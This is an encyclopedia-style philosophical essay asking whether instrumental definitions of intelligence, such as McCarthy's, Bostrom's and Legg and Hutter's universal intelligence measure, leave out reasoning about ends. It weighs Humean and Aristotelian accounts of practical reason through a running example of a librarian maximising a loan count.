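# Whether instrumental definitions of intelligence wrongly leave out reasoning about ends

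## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve given goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Such definitions are instrumental because they treat thinking as a means to a goal and leave open whether the goal is worth reaching. Critics object that these definitions are too narrow, since working out what to aim at is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Philosophers were debating what reason can contribute to the choice of aims long before there were computers. The question now also matters in practice, because some well-known arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a highly capable system could pursue almost any goal.

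Suppose a town council asks a librarian to improve the town library and decides to judge the result by the number of loans in a year. The librarian buys more thrillers and fewer reference books. She cuts the loan period from three weeks to one, so that a slow reader has to borrow the same novel three times. The reading room, where pensioners read the newspapers and children do their homework, produces no loans, so she fills it with shelves. Loans double. At some point she may notice that loans are a poor measure of a good library. If a computer program were given the same instruction and the same score, would noticing this be part of its intelligence, or a separate quality that an intelligent program might lack?

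Philosophers call something a person pursues for its own sake an end, and whatever the person does to reach it a means. AI writers similarly distinguish a final goal, which an agent (a person, animal or program that acts) pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Cutting the loan period is an instrumental goal. Loans are also instrumental for the council, which uses them as a proxy for a good library. The council may want a good library for its own sake or for the sake of something further, such as a town whose children read well. The program may have no goal beyond the loans themselves.

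The answer therefore depends partly on how the goal is described. If the librarian's goal is a good library, discovering that the loan count is misleading is ordinary instrumental reasoning, like discovering that a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and any definition of intelligence as goal achievement can include it. If her goal is the loan count itself, the same discovery does not help her achieve it. The dispute is about agents whose goal really is the count, and about a librarian who wants a good library but has not yet settled what a good library would be.

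### McCarthy, Sutton, Russell and Bostrom

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence instrumentally as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. The word "computational" excludes other things that help an agent succeed. For example, a librarian with twice the budget will lend more books without being more intelligent. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees.

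Asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. In the planning programs he described, somebody writes down the goal before the program begins. The program starts with that goal, general facts about the world and facts about the particular situation, and from these it generates a strategy, usually a sequence of actions.

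Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), thought that McCarthy's definition needed an account of what it is for a system to have a goal. Sutton (2016), in *The Definition of Intelligence*, borrowed one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which having a goal is a matter of the stance an observer takes towards the system. For example, the resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, used this account to defend McCarthy, describing a goal-achieving system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He was commenting on *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, in which the AI researcher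 Pei Wang (2019) proposed a rival definition without referring to goals, describing intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Sutton's addition makes McCarthy's definition easier to apply, but harder to use in deciding whether the librarian has changed her goal. Suppose she gives up chasing loans and reopens the reading room. An observer can say that she changed her goal, or that she wanted a good library all along and has only now seen how to get one. Both descriptions refer to outcomes, and Sutton's test does not obviously favour either. If goals exist only in useful descriptions of behaviour, there is little difference between revising an end and finding a better means to an old one, yet the whole dispute depends on that difference.

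Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's best-known textbook, gave a similar definition in a 2019 book. He wrote that an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). Under this definition, an agent that chose well on the evidence it had is not less intelligent because bad luck made it fail. Russell also described the field's usual practice, which he called the standard model: people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and set it running. People therefore supply the machine's objective, whereas the definition refers to what the entity itself wants.

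The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more explicit than any of these writers about what he was leaving out. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he stipulated that "intelligence" would mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He used this definition for his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He distinguished intelligence from "rationality", which some philosophers take to include having sensible preferences.

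Bostrom illustrated the gap with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he would rather have agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and claimed only that the man need not be unintelligent, because he could be faultless at predicting events and arranging for his worst suffering to fall on Tuesdays. By the same standard, a program would be very intelligent if it raised the loan count with great foresight but never considered what a library is for.

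### Rewards and utilities

To make any of these sentences usable by a machine, researchers write the goal as numbers, commonly with a reward function or a utility function. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that makes the total large. The library program might receive one point per loan. A utility function comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and ranks outcomes numerically by how much an agent prefers them.

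According to decision theory, an agent that is unsure what will happen should maximise expected utility. To calculate the expected utility of a choice, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose utility is the number of extra loans. A shelf of thrillers is certain to bring 400. A set of local histories has an even chance of bringing 1,000 or none, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500, and the librarian should buy the histories. If she assigned utility to children finishing their homework instead, she would probably maximise expected utility by buying neither and keeping the reading room. The calculation works equally well with either utility function, and it includes no step for judging which function is better to have.

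Müller and Cannon observe that the revision of utility functions plays a very minor role even in decision theory, which is a theory of how people ought to choose. They quote the philosopher Vassend, who found it puzzling that the literature had neglected the possibility, given that nothing in the formal theory prevents it. One could hold the probabilities fixed and update the utilities, the reverse of the usual practice. So the omission looks more like a habit of the theorists than a result they have proved. Still, to guide such an update, the formalism would need an additional rule for when a change of utilities is an improvement, and that rule would be a theory of reasoning about ends.

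Sutton takes rewards to be the natural way to complete McCarthy's definition. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he repeated the definition and reasoned that an agent must have a goal, that the modern way to formulate a goal is as reward, and that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is therefore intelligent "almost by definition". Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that maximising reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence. Sutton explained in the interview that he meant reward to be enough to specify the problem. Solving it takes much more, including a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to the use of a single number. A library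 could score loans, visits and homework separately, but that would still leave open whether those are the right things to score.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact version of the instrumental definition is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they began with ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. One came from Robert Sternberg, for whom intelligence is "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence concerns an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds in some sense, and can learn when the environment is unfamiliar. Success implies a goal, but "What the goal is, is not specified". They summarized intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

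The summary may have left something out. One of the ten definitions comes from Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test. He held that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgement, "otherwise called good sense". In ordinary speech, a person of good sense does not devote her life to a silly aim, however efficiently she could pursue it. Binet also spoke of adapting oneself to circumstances, which fits the summary better, so it is hard to be sure how much he meant by "good sense". But a reader who started from Binet alone might not have arrived at a definition that leaves the goal unspecified.

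Legg and Hutter then had to decide how an agent would know its goal. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude agents without language, such as dogs and cats. They chose to use rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, but how to do so varies between environments, and the agent has to find out.

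The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next perception, including reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so the sums stay finite and they don't need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones.

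K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most. Σ denotes the sum of the weighted results over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, of which there are infinitely many. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the total.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. A sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. The formula also gives plausible rankings. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight.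 A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment by its simplicity and its fit with experience, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No procedure computes K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact Υ.

Critics have mostly objected to parts of the formula other than the goals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, treats Υ as a single-number measure of performance in decision making and rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. With different weights, the score would still be a sum of rewards collected.

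The reward in this definition is part of the environment μ, which is the important feature for the present question. The agent π only chooses actions, and the environment determines what counts as doing well. Legg and Hutter concede that this is artificial, since the universe does not provide rewards and humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as when someone touches a hot object and feels pain. They considered moving the reward into the agent, but saw that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought it would be more accurate to separate the system that sets the goals from both the agent and the environment, but for their purposes they made it part of the environment.

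Their reason is a good one against letting an agent decide its own score at will, but it doesn't apply to an agent that assesses its goals and responds to reasons in doing so. A librarian who concludes that loans are a poor measure is still not free to be satisfied with any result, and if she has thought well, she has probably made her job harder. The framework has no place for an agent that assesses its goals, even in the version with a separate goal system, because there too the agent only collects rewards that the goal system gives it.

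A toy calculation with two environments shows the effect, though real environments are far more complex and the true sum has infinitely many terms. The first environment takes 2 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/4, and it rewards the agent for finding readers the books they ask for. The second takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8, and it rewards the agent for stamping one book in and out all day, with each stamp counted as a loan. The maximum reward in each is 1.

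An agent that pursues any reward it finds collects 1 in each environment, so it scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.375. A second agent sees just as quickly where the reward comes from in the second environment, but judges that stamping the same book all day is worthless and declines. It scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.25. A third agent, too dull to discover that stamping produces the reward, also scores 0.25. Υ does not distinguish declining a reward from failing to find it, so the second agent counts as less intelligent than the first and no more intelligent than the third.

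Legg and Hutter answer the complaint that their measure ignores understanding or consciousness by saying that such things matter to the extent that they affect measurable performance, and that Υ already reflects them where they do. The same reply could apply to thinking critically about goals. If the council reviewed the library after a year and rewarded only what it then recognised as improvement, an agent that had realised the loan count was a poor measure of improvement would do better than one that had not. The measure therefore leaves some room for thought about goals. But such thought raises an agent's score only where the environment rewards it, and the agent in the toy case declined something because it judged the thing worthless, to its own disadvantage.

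This result depends on putting the reward outside the agent, which not every instrumental definition does. Russell's wording does not count against the agent that declines to stamp books, because the agent does not want the reward and so does not fail to get what it wants. But on the same wording, an agent that wanted only what it already had would achieve everything it wanted with no effort, and it would be strange to call it highly intelligent for that. Legg and Hutter's external reward prevents this, but it also counts the refusal to stamp books against the agent.

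### Three things that "leaving out ends" can mean

A definition of intelligence can leave out ends in at least three ways, which are easily confused. It may not mention them, just as a definition of running speed does not mention where the runner is going. It may imply that assessing ends is not part of intelligence, so that a librarian who realizes the loan count is a poor goal shows some other quality. Or its author may believe that no one can reason about ends, because agents simply have their final goals and there can be no reasons for or against them.

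McCarthy's definition leaves open whether intelligence includes reasoning about ends. One might object that he wrote what intelligence "is", and that a definition excludes whatever it does not include. But he did not specify which computations belong to the ability to achieve goals, and admitted that nobody yet could. People who are good at achieving things in the world may be so partly because they think well about what to attempt, and if so, his definition already covers that thinking. Russell's definition also leaves open how an entity comes to want what it wants.

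Bostrom goes further, though only for the purposes of his argument. He uses "intelligence" in a sense in which failing to assess one's final goals is not a failure of intelligence. He does not claim that such assessment is impossible. He allows that there might be objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on, and that an agent could still be superb at means-ends reasoning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Legg and Hutter's informal summary, like McCarthy's sentence, does not address the assessment of goals, but their formula gives an agent a lower score if it assesses a reward and turns it down. Müller and Cannon make the corresponding point about AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, which cannot revise its reward function.

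None of these definitions includes the claim that it is impossible to reason about ends. Someone who holds that view needs an argument about what reason is and what it can do, and most writers turn to David Hume's.

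## The Humean view: reason serves ends it does not choose

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume attacked the old view that reason ought to govern the passions. He used "passions" to mean wants, aversions and emotions of every kind, and he used "reason" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the discovery of truth and falsehood. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion.

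### Hume's two arguments

Hume divided reasoning into demonstration, which traces relations between ideas as mathematics does, and reasoning from experience about causes and effects. He argued that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt, and without some such want the total would not interest him. Reasoning about causes also depends on a want. A person who expects pleasure or pain from something feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she learns will cause that thing. If she cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected does not move her. For example, a librarian who discovers that shorter loan periods raise the number of loans will shorten them only if she already cares about the number or about something it brings.

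Hume then inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce action on its own, which he had just denied. So what people call a struggle between reason and passion must be one between two passions. His most famous line, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", comes from this argument.

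Hume's other argument concerns truth. A belief represents the world, and is false if the world is not as the belief represents it. Hume claimed that a passion represents nothing. It is "an original existence", and a man's anger, like his thirst or his height, does not refer to anything beyond itself. Reason detects only truth and falsehood, and a passion is neither true nor false, so the two cannot conflict.

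Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist or chooses means that will not work. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, gives the example of a man who sees a fruit at a distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and then takes a wrong way of reaching it. Hume insisted that no third kind of error is possible. Both of the man's errors lie in his judgements, so strictly speaking his desire is not unreasonable, though it will normally go once he corrects them.

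Hume therefore held that preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" is not contrary to reason, provided the preference does not rest on a false belief. He said the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. He was not recommending either choice, and he thought that kindness to children and general benevolence were part of human nature. Actions can be "laudable or blameable", he wrote, but not reasonable or unreasonable.

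From this Hume concluded that moral distinctions do not come from reason, since moral views move people and reason cannot. He also argued that anyone who believed in eternal moral truths would have to show that those truths must move every well-disposed rational mind, however unlike a human one, because knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it. He thought no one could show this, because only experience reveals what causes what.

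Both arguments are weakest in their premises. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, grants that the arguments are valid but finds that they beg the question. Someone who believes that people can reason their way to a decision will count this as a third kind of reasoning, alongside the mathematical and the empirical. A state of mind may also be able to both respond to facts and drive action, as emotions seem to do. The librarian's anger at the council, for example, is about something and may be fair or unfair.

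Millgram thinks these premises looked natural to Hume because he held the theory of ideas, which philosophers have since abandoned. On that theory, ideas are like pictures, which represent things by resembling them, and a belief in a golden mountain differs from a daydream about one only by being more vivid. Making the belief more vivid does not turn it into a desire, so Hume had to treat desires as states that picture nothing. Millgram concludes that modern philosophers who reject the theory cannot borrow Hume's arguments. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) argues instead that the arguments can be rebuilt on assumptions a modern Humean accepts.

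### Direction of fit

The best-known modern replacement allows desires to be about things. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers say that the list and the record have different directions of fit, and that desires are like the list and beliefs like the record.

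Smith (1987) turned this comparison into an argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. He explained direction of fit by how states of mind tend to behave. When a librarian finds the reading room locked, her belief that it is open tends to disappear, but her desire that it be open tends to persist and lead her to fetch the key. Smith argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must be made to fit, and such a state is a desire. He concluded that every reason that moves someone includes a desire, and that no belief is enough by itself.

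This is a better argument than either of Hume's, but it may prove less than it seems to. Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith responded by restating his theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", which include all three. The librarian's conviction that the town owes its children a quiet room might then also count as a pro-attitude, if it moves her to act. An opponent can also propose that a moral conviction has both directions of fit at once, because it disappears when the evidence goes against it and prompts action while it lasts. Humeans usually reply that a person can keep the conviction and lose the motivation, as when someone who is depressed still judges that she ought to help her friend but no longer feels any pull to do it. That seems right about many cases, but it does not show that the judgement never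 moves anyone by itself when she is well.

Even if every action needs a desire, that desire might have come from reasoning. To address this, Sinhababu adds the principle that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. He notes that his version of the theory is stronger than Smith's. A Humean needs this stronger version to draw conclusions about ends as well as about what action requires.

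### Three claims that people attribute to Hume

Arguments about intelligence often conflate the claims that beliefs alone do not motivate, that no end is contrary to reason, and that intelligence is skill with means. None of these claims follows from another without further premises.

The claim that beliefs alone do not motivate does not imply that no end is contrary to reason. Parfit imagines a man who does not mind agony as long as it falls on a Tuesday. If beliefs alone do not motivate, telling him that Tuesday's pain will hurt as much as any other may leave him unmoved. That doesn't show that his preference is reasonable, any more than a student's failure to be convinced by a proof shows that the proof is faulty. Smith accepts the Humean account of motivation and also holds that morality consists of requirements of reason. Hume got from the claim about motivation to the claim about ends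 only by adding that reason deals in nothing but truth and falsehood. The reverse inference also fails. Even if no end were contrary to reason, the bare belief that a child was about to fall might make a passer-by lunge to catch her, with no desire in between.

The claim about intelligence is even more independent. Bostrom, for one, only stipulated it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's thesis about reason and morality, but says that it uses "normatively thinner" concepts, which imply less about what anybody ought to do. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what he means. He also reports Bostrom's argument that orthogonality could hold even if the Humean theory of motivation were false.

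A writer can use the word in this way without accepting Hume's view of reason. But anyone who thinks that intelligence is only skill with means needs something like the claim that no end is contrary to reason, because if some ends were, recognising them would look very much like an exercise of intelligence.

### What a Humean can explain

The obvious difficulty for this claim is that people often seem to reason about their ends. They decide that a career was not worth the trouble, or that they have been neglecting their friends. A Humean has to show that such thinking starts from something the person already wanted, and can do so in surprisingly many cases.

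Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, held that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to her "subjective motivational set". This set contains her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to value things. None of these need be selfish, and deliberation can add to the set or remove things from it.

Some changes only correct a belief. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. Other changes produce new instrumental goals, as when the librarian takes up bookkeeping because she wants a larger budget and ends up spending her evenings on it. Someone watching her might suppose she had acquired a new end.

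Conflict between ends explains more of our reasoning about them. The librarian wants a quiet room for the pensioners and a lively one for the children. She may be able to have both by giving the children the afternoons. If not, she has to consider which matters more to her. Williams points out that she can do this without assuming that the two ends provide different amounts of some single good.

People can also be mistaken about what they want. The council might close the reading room, be dismayed, and realise that it had always cared about more than loans. Or people might know what they want only in outline, as in Williams's example of deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. Aristotelians call this kind of thinking specification and treat it as reasoning about ends in its own right, whereas a Humean can say that the desire for entertainment was there from the start and controlled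 the search.

Imagination has the largest effects. According to Williams, someone may want a thing only because she has never clearly pictured what it would be like, and may stop wanting it once she does. Imagination can also create new desires. If the council members imagined walking through a library with no chairs, they might stop wanting what they had asked for.

Hume also explained why none of this feels like obeying a passion. He wrote that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are calm and cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. When the librarian coolly concludes that her aim was unworthy, her conclusion may come from a quiet affection for the people who use the library rather than from reason. But it is hard to say what observation would count against this explanation, because any reflection that changes a person's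 ends can be attributed to a passion too calm for her to notice.

Williams did draw a limit, which he illustrated with a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of sound deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks the family's claim is false. For it to be true, Owen would have to be able to reach a new motive by deliberating correctly, and he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. Opponents reply that this assumes correct deliberation must start from an existing motive, which they deny. Williams thought it was up to them to describe deliberation that starts some other way, which seems fair.

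His account also creates a problem for some instrumental definitions of intelligence. He rejects the view that deliberation only finds causal means to satisfy desires, calling it "sub-Humean" and too simple. On his account, deliberation also includes weighing ends against each other, filling in vague ones and imagining what success would be like. If "skill with means" excludes these activities, a Humean has no more reason than anyone else to accept it as a full account of practical thought.

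How far such deliberation can go depends on what the agent already cares about. The librarian has dozens of concerns that could lead her to reject the loan count as a goal. A program whose only final goal was that count would have no competing goal to weigh and no vague goal to clarify. It could predict in perfect detail a library where one book was stamped in and out all day, and still have no reason to avoid that outcome. On this view, the librarian and the program differ in their goals, and the program need not be less intelligent.

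### The regress argument

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and Nobel laureate in economics, also thought that reason takes its ends from elsewhere. In a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), which Boris Smus quotes in his notes on the book, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says that it "cannot tell us where to go". Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024) opens with a passage saying that reason needs some facts about the world and some values to be achieved before it can choose an action. Simon had built the same idea into his definition of substantive rationality as behaviour suited to "given goals" under given conditions.

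The usual argument that values must come from outside reason is a regress. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought that none was possible.

The argument applies to criticism of ends as well as to support for them. Suppose the librarian says that the loan count is not worth pursuing. She needs a standard by which it falls short, perhaps how much it helps readers. If she cares about helping readers, that is one of her ends, and somebody can ask what makes it worth pursuing. If she doesn't, she can accept that the loan count falls short by that standard and still have no motive to give it up. So either the questions go on for ever or they stop at an end she has not judged by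 anything else. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram's doctoral thesis, describes this as a natural route to the view that all practical reasoning is about means, although it attacks that view.

But beliefs face the same regress. Someone who believes that the library opens at nine may cite the sign on the door, but she can then be asked why she trusts the sign, and why she trusts whatever she cites next. She too must keep giving reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop. Few people conclude from this that no belief is contrary to reason. If the regress showed that ends are beyond criticism, it would show the same about beliefs, and Hume could not say that the man with the fruit had made an error.

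A Humean can answer that chains of belief have a better stopping point, because they end in perception, which depends on how things are, whereas a basic desire has nothing it must match. That difference is real, but an argument based on it rests on direction of fit and no longer on the regress. The difference is also only partial, because many hypotheses fit the same observations, so observation alone does not settle what to believe. Legg and Hutter had to build a preference for simple environments into their formula, and no experiment could have given it to them. Reasoning about facts therefore also relies on standards that it does not get from the facts. If people can reasonably rely on those standards, the Humean needs a further argument to show that they cannot reasonably rely on a standard for ends.

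Another way to stop the regress is to let ends support one another. The librarian's wish to help children read, her loyalty to the pensioners and her dislike of wasting public money may each give her reason to adjust the others. She can question any of them while keeping the others fixed, and none has to be the foundation. Many philosophers think beliefs support one another in this way.

Mutual support answers the regress as stated, because it removes the need for a single unjudged end at the bottom. But it gives critics of the Humean view only a weak test of ends. A man whose cruel ends fitted together perfectly would pass, and an agent with only one end would pass trivially, because it has no other end to conflict with. The Humean can add that testing ends against each other is just a longer version of the deliberation Williams described. Millgram's thesis suggests a way to test ends against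 something besides other ends, since finding out what one wants can force one to revise it. That helps if experience can show that an end is mistaken, and not merely that it is disappointing by the standard of some other end.

It remains unclear whether the librarian is making an error if she knows that two of her ends conflict and does not mind. People who hold contradictory beliefs are at fault whether or not they want to be consistent. If the same is true of people with conflicting ends, then the will is subject to a requirement of reason that does not come from any desire. Hume may have rejected even the most modest requirement of this kind.

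### Whether Hume thought people ought to take the means to their ends

Philosophers commonly call the view that reason serves given ends "Humean", and most who hold it assume that someone who wants an end rationally ought to take the means to it. Millgram argues that Hume did not make this assumption in the *Treatise*. If reason alone never leads to action, and passions are never contrary to reason, then there is no practical reasoning, not even from ends to means. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, learns there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still does not come to want to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, the man is unusual but has made no mistake. Millgram allows that Hume may have changed his mind by the time of the *Enquiry*, where the exercise example looks like means-end reasoning.

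Jean Hampton reached a similar reading in the same year and thought the view defied common sense. According to Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2009), she relied on Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason for a person to prefer his own acknowledged lesser good to his greater. She took the "greater good" to be the means to what the person prefers more. Finlay rejects this interpretation because it makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. He still agrees with her conclusion. If no action can be contrary to reason, then failing to take a means cannot be either.

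Unlike Hampton, Finlay thinks Hume was right. He argues that a genuine command of reason must be one that a person could disobey and could see as reasonable to expect of her. "Take the means to your ends" is not reasonable as it stands. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, reason does not require him to steal. At most, it requires him to take the means or give up the end. Finlay doubts that anyone can disobey this. On his view, a person who will not take the one step she believes necessary has stopped willing the end, whatever she says. This is close to Sutton's account of goals, on which it would not be useful to describe a program as pursuing loans if it never did anything to raise the loan count. Smokers who sincerely intend to stop and then buy another packet are the obvious counterexample, and a Humean must say that they no longer intended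 to stop when they bought it.

Either answer is awkward for anyone who wants to confine reason to means. If reason requires people to take the means to their ends, whatever they desire, then at least one requirement does not come from desire, and rationalists such as Christine Korsgaard ask why it should be the only one. If reason does not require this, then ignoring the means is no more irrational than having a worthless end, and reason has no special authority over means. Definitions of intelligence as an ability avoid the problem because they do not address rationality. McCarthy's definition, for example, describes what an agent can achieve, not whether achieving less would be irrational. Such definitions therefore give no reason to think that ends cannot be rational or irrational.

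## The Aristotelian view: intelligence includes working out what is worth pursuing

Aristotle thought that people can be mistaken about their ends, and that avoiding the mistake takes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the excellence of thinking well about how to live and act. The *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC) contrasts it with *deinotes*, or cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target a person has set herself. Aristotle wrote that cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. He thought practical wisdom needs a good target, so nobody can have it without being good.

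### Cleverness and practical wisdom

McCarthy and Bostrom defined intelligence much as Aristotle described cleverness. A librarian who doubles her loans by shortening the loan period is clever in his sense, whether or not the number of loans matters. Aristotle held that practical wisdom requires this ability. That seems right, since a librarian who understood exactly what her town needed but could never keep to a budget would not be wise about running a library. An Aristotelian can therefore accept that instrumental definitions describe something real, but she objects to calling it intelligence when it is only one part of practical intelligence.

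Aristotle distinguished deliberating well in relation to a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which requires reaching what is in fact good. A bad man who is clever may get exactly what he planned to get. In one sense he has deliberated correctly, but he "will have got for himself a great evil". In Aristotle's terms, Legg and Hutter's formula measures success in relation to particular ends. Adding up that success over infinitely many environments does not make it a measure of intelligence without qualification, because an agent could do well at every task anyone set it and have no idea which tasks were worth setting.

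Another of Aristotle's remarks supports the instrumental view. He noted that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom. A cataloguer who misfiles a book to test a trainee has lost none of her skill, whereas a librarian who knowingly ruins the library shows a lack of practical wisdom, however well she understands what she is doing. People usually talk about intelligence as they talk about the cataloguer's skill, since a bright pupil who fails an exam on purpose is still bright. So practical wisdom seems to include a disposition to act on what one understands, which intelligence does not. An Aristotelian can reply that only the understanding of ends needs to count as intelligence, but this separates that understanding from the disposition to act on it. Aristotle thought the two were inseparable, because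 he believed that only a good person sees the end correctly.

Aristotle's reason was that wickedness deceives people about "the starting-points of action", the premises about what is best from which they work out what to do. Hume allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief about whether a thing exists or how to get it. Aristotle thought it could also rest on a false belief about whether the thing is worth having. He compared a person with such a belief to a sick man who finds wholesome food bitter. A Humean will ask what the belief can be checked against, as the sick man's judgment of the food can be checked against his health. Aristotle's answer was that there is a good life for human beings, just as there is a healthy condition of the human body. If there is no such fact, people cannot make this additional kind of error.

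Aristotle thought that people who are able in other subjects can still make this error. He wrote that pleasure and pain distort people's judgements about what to do, but not their judgements about the angles of a triangle. Young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. He also repeated the common opinion that Thales and Anaxagoras knew difficult and remarkable things but were ignorant of their own advantage. On his view, then, someone can have great intellectual power and a poor grasp of ends, so his view gives little support to the claim that very intelligent agents must have good ends.

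### Whether people deliberate about ends

In Book III of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle seems to agree entirely with Hume when he writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards to a step he can take now, as a geometer works backwards from a finished figure to the first line she can draw. Aristotle added that if people always deliberated, they would go on for ever, which anticipates the regress argument.

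The philosopher David Wiggins proposed an influential solution in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, first published in 1975–76 (reprinted as Wiggins 1980). The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" is literally "the things toward the ends", and Wiggins pointed out that a thing can be "toward" an end in two ways. It can cause the end, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain, where the person could have described the result completely beforehand. It can also be part of what achieving the end consists in. If a town wants a good library, new shelves are a means of the first kind, and the town would lose nothing by going without them if the books could stay in order anyway. A quiet place to read is part of what makes the library good, so a town without one would have less of what it wanted.

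On this reading, a doctor who never asks whether to heal may still have to ask what health would be for a patient of ninety who would rather walk in some pain than lie comfortably in bed. Wiggins concluded that finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom. He also attributed to Aristotle the view, incompatible with Hume's view of the passions, that people wish for the good because they think it good, and not merely the other way around.

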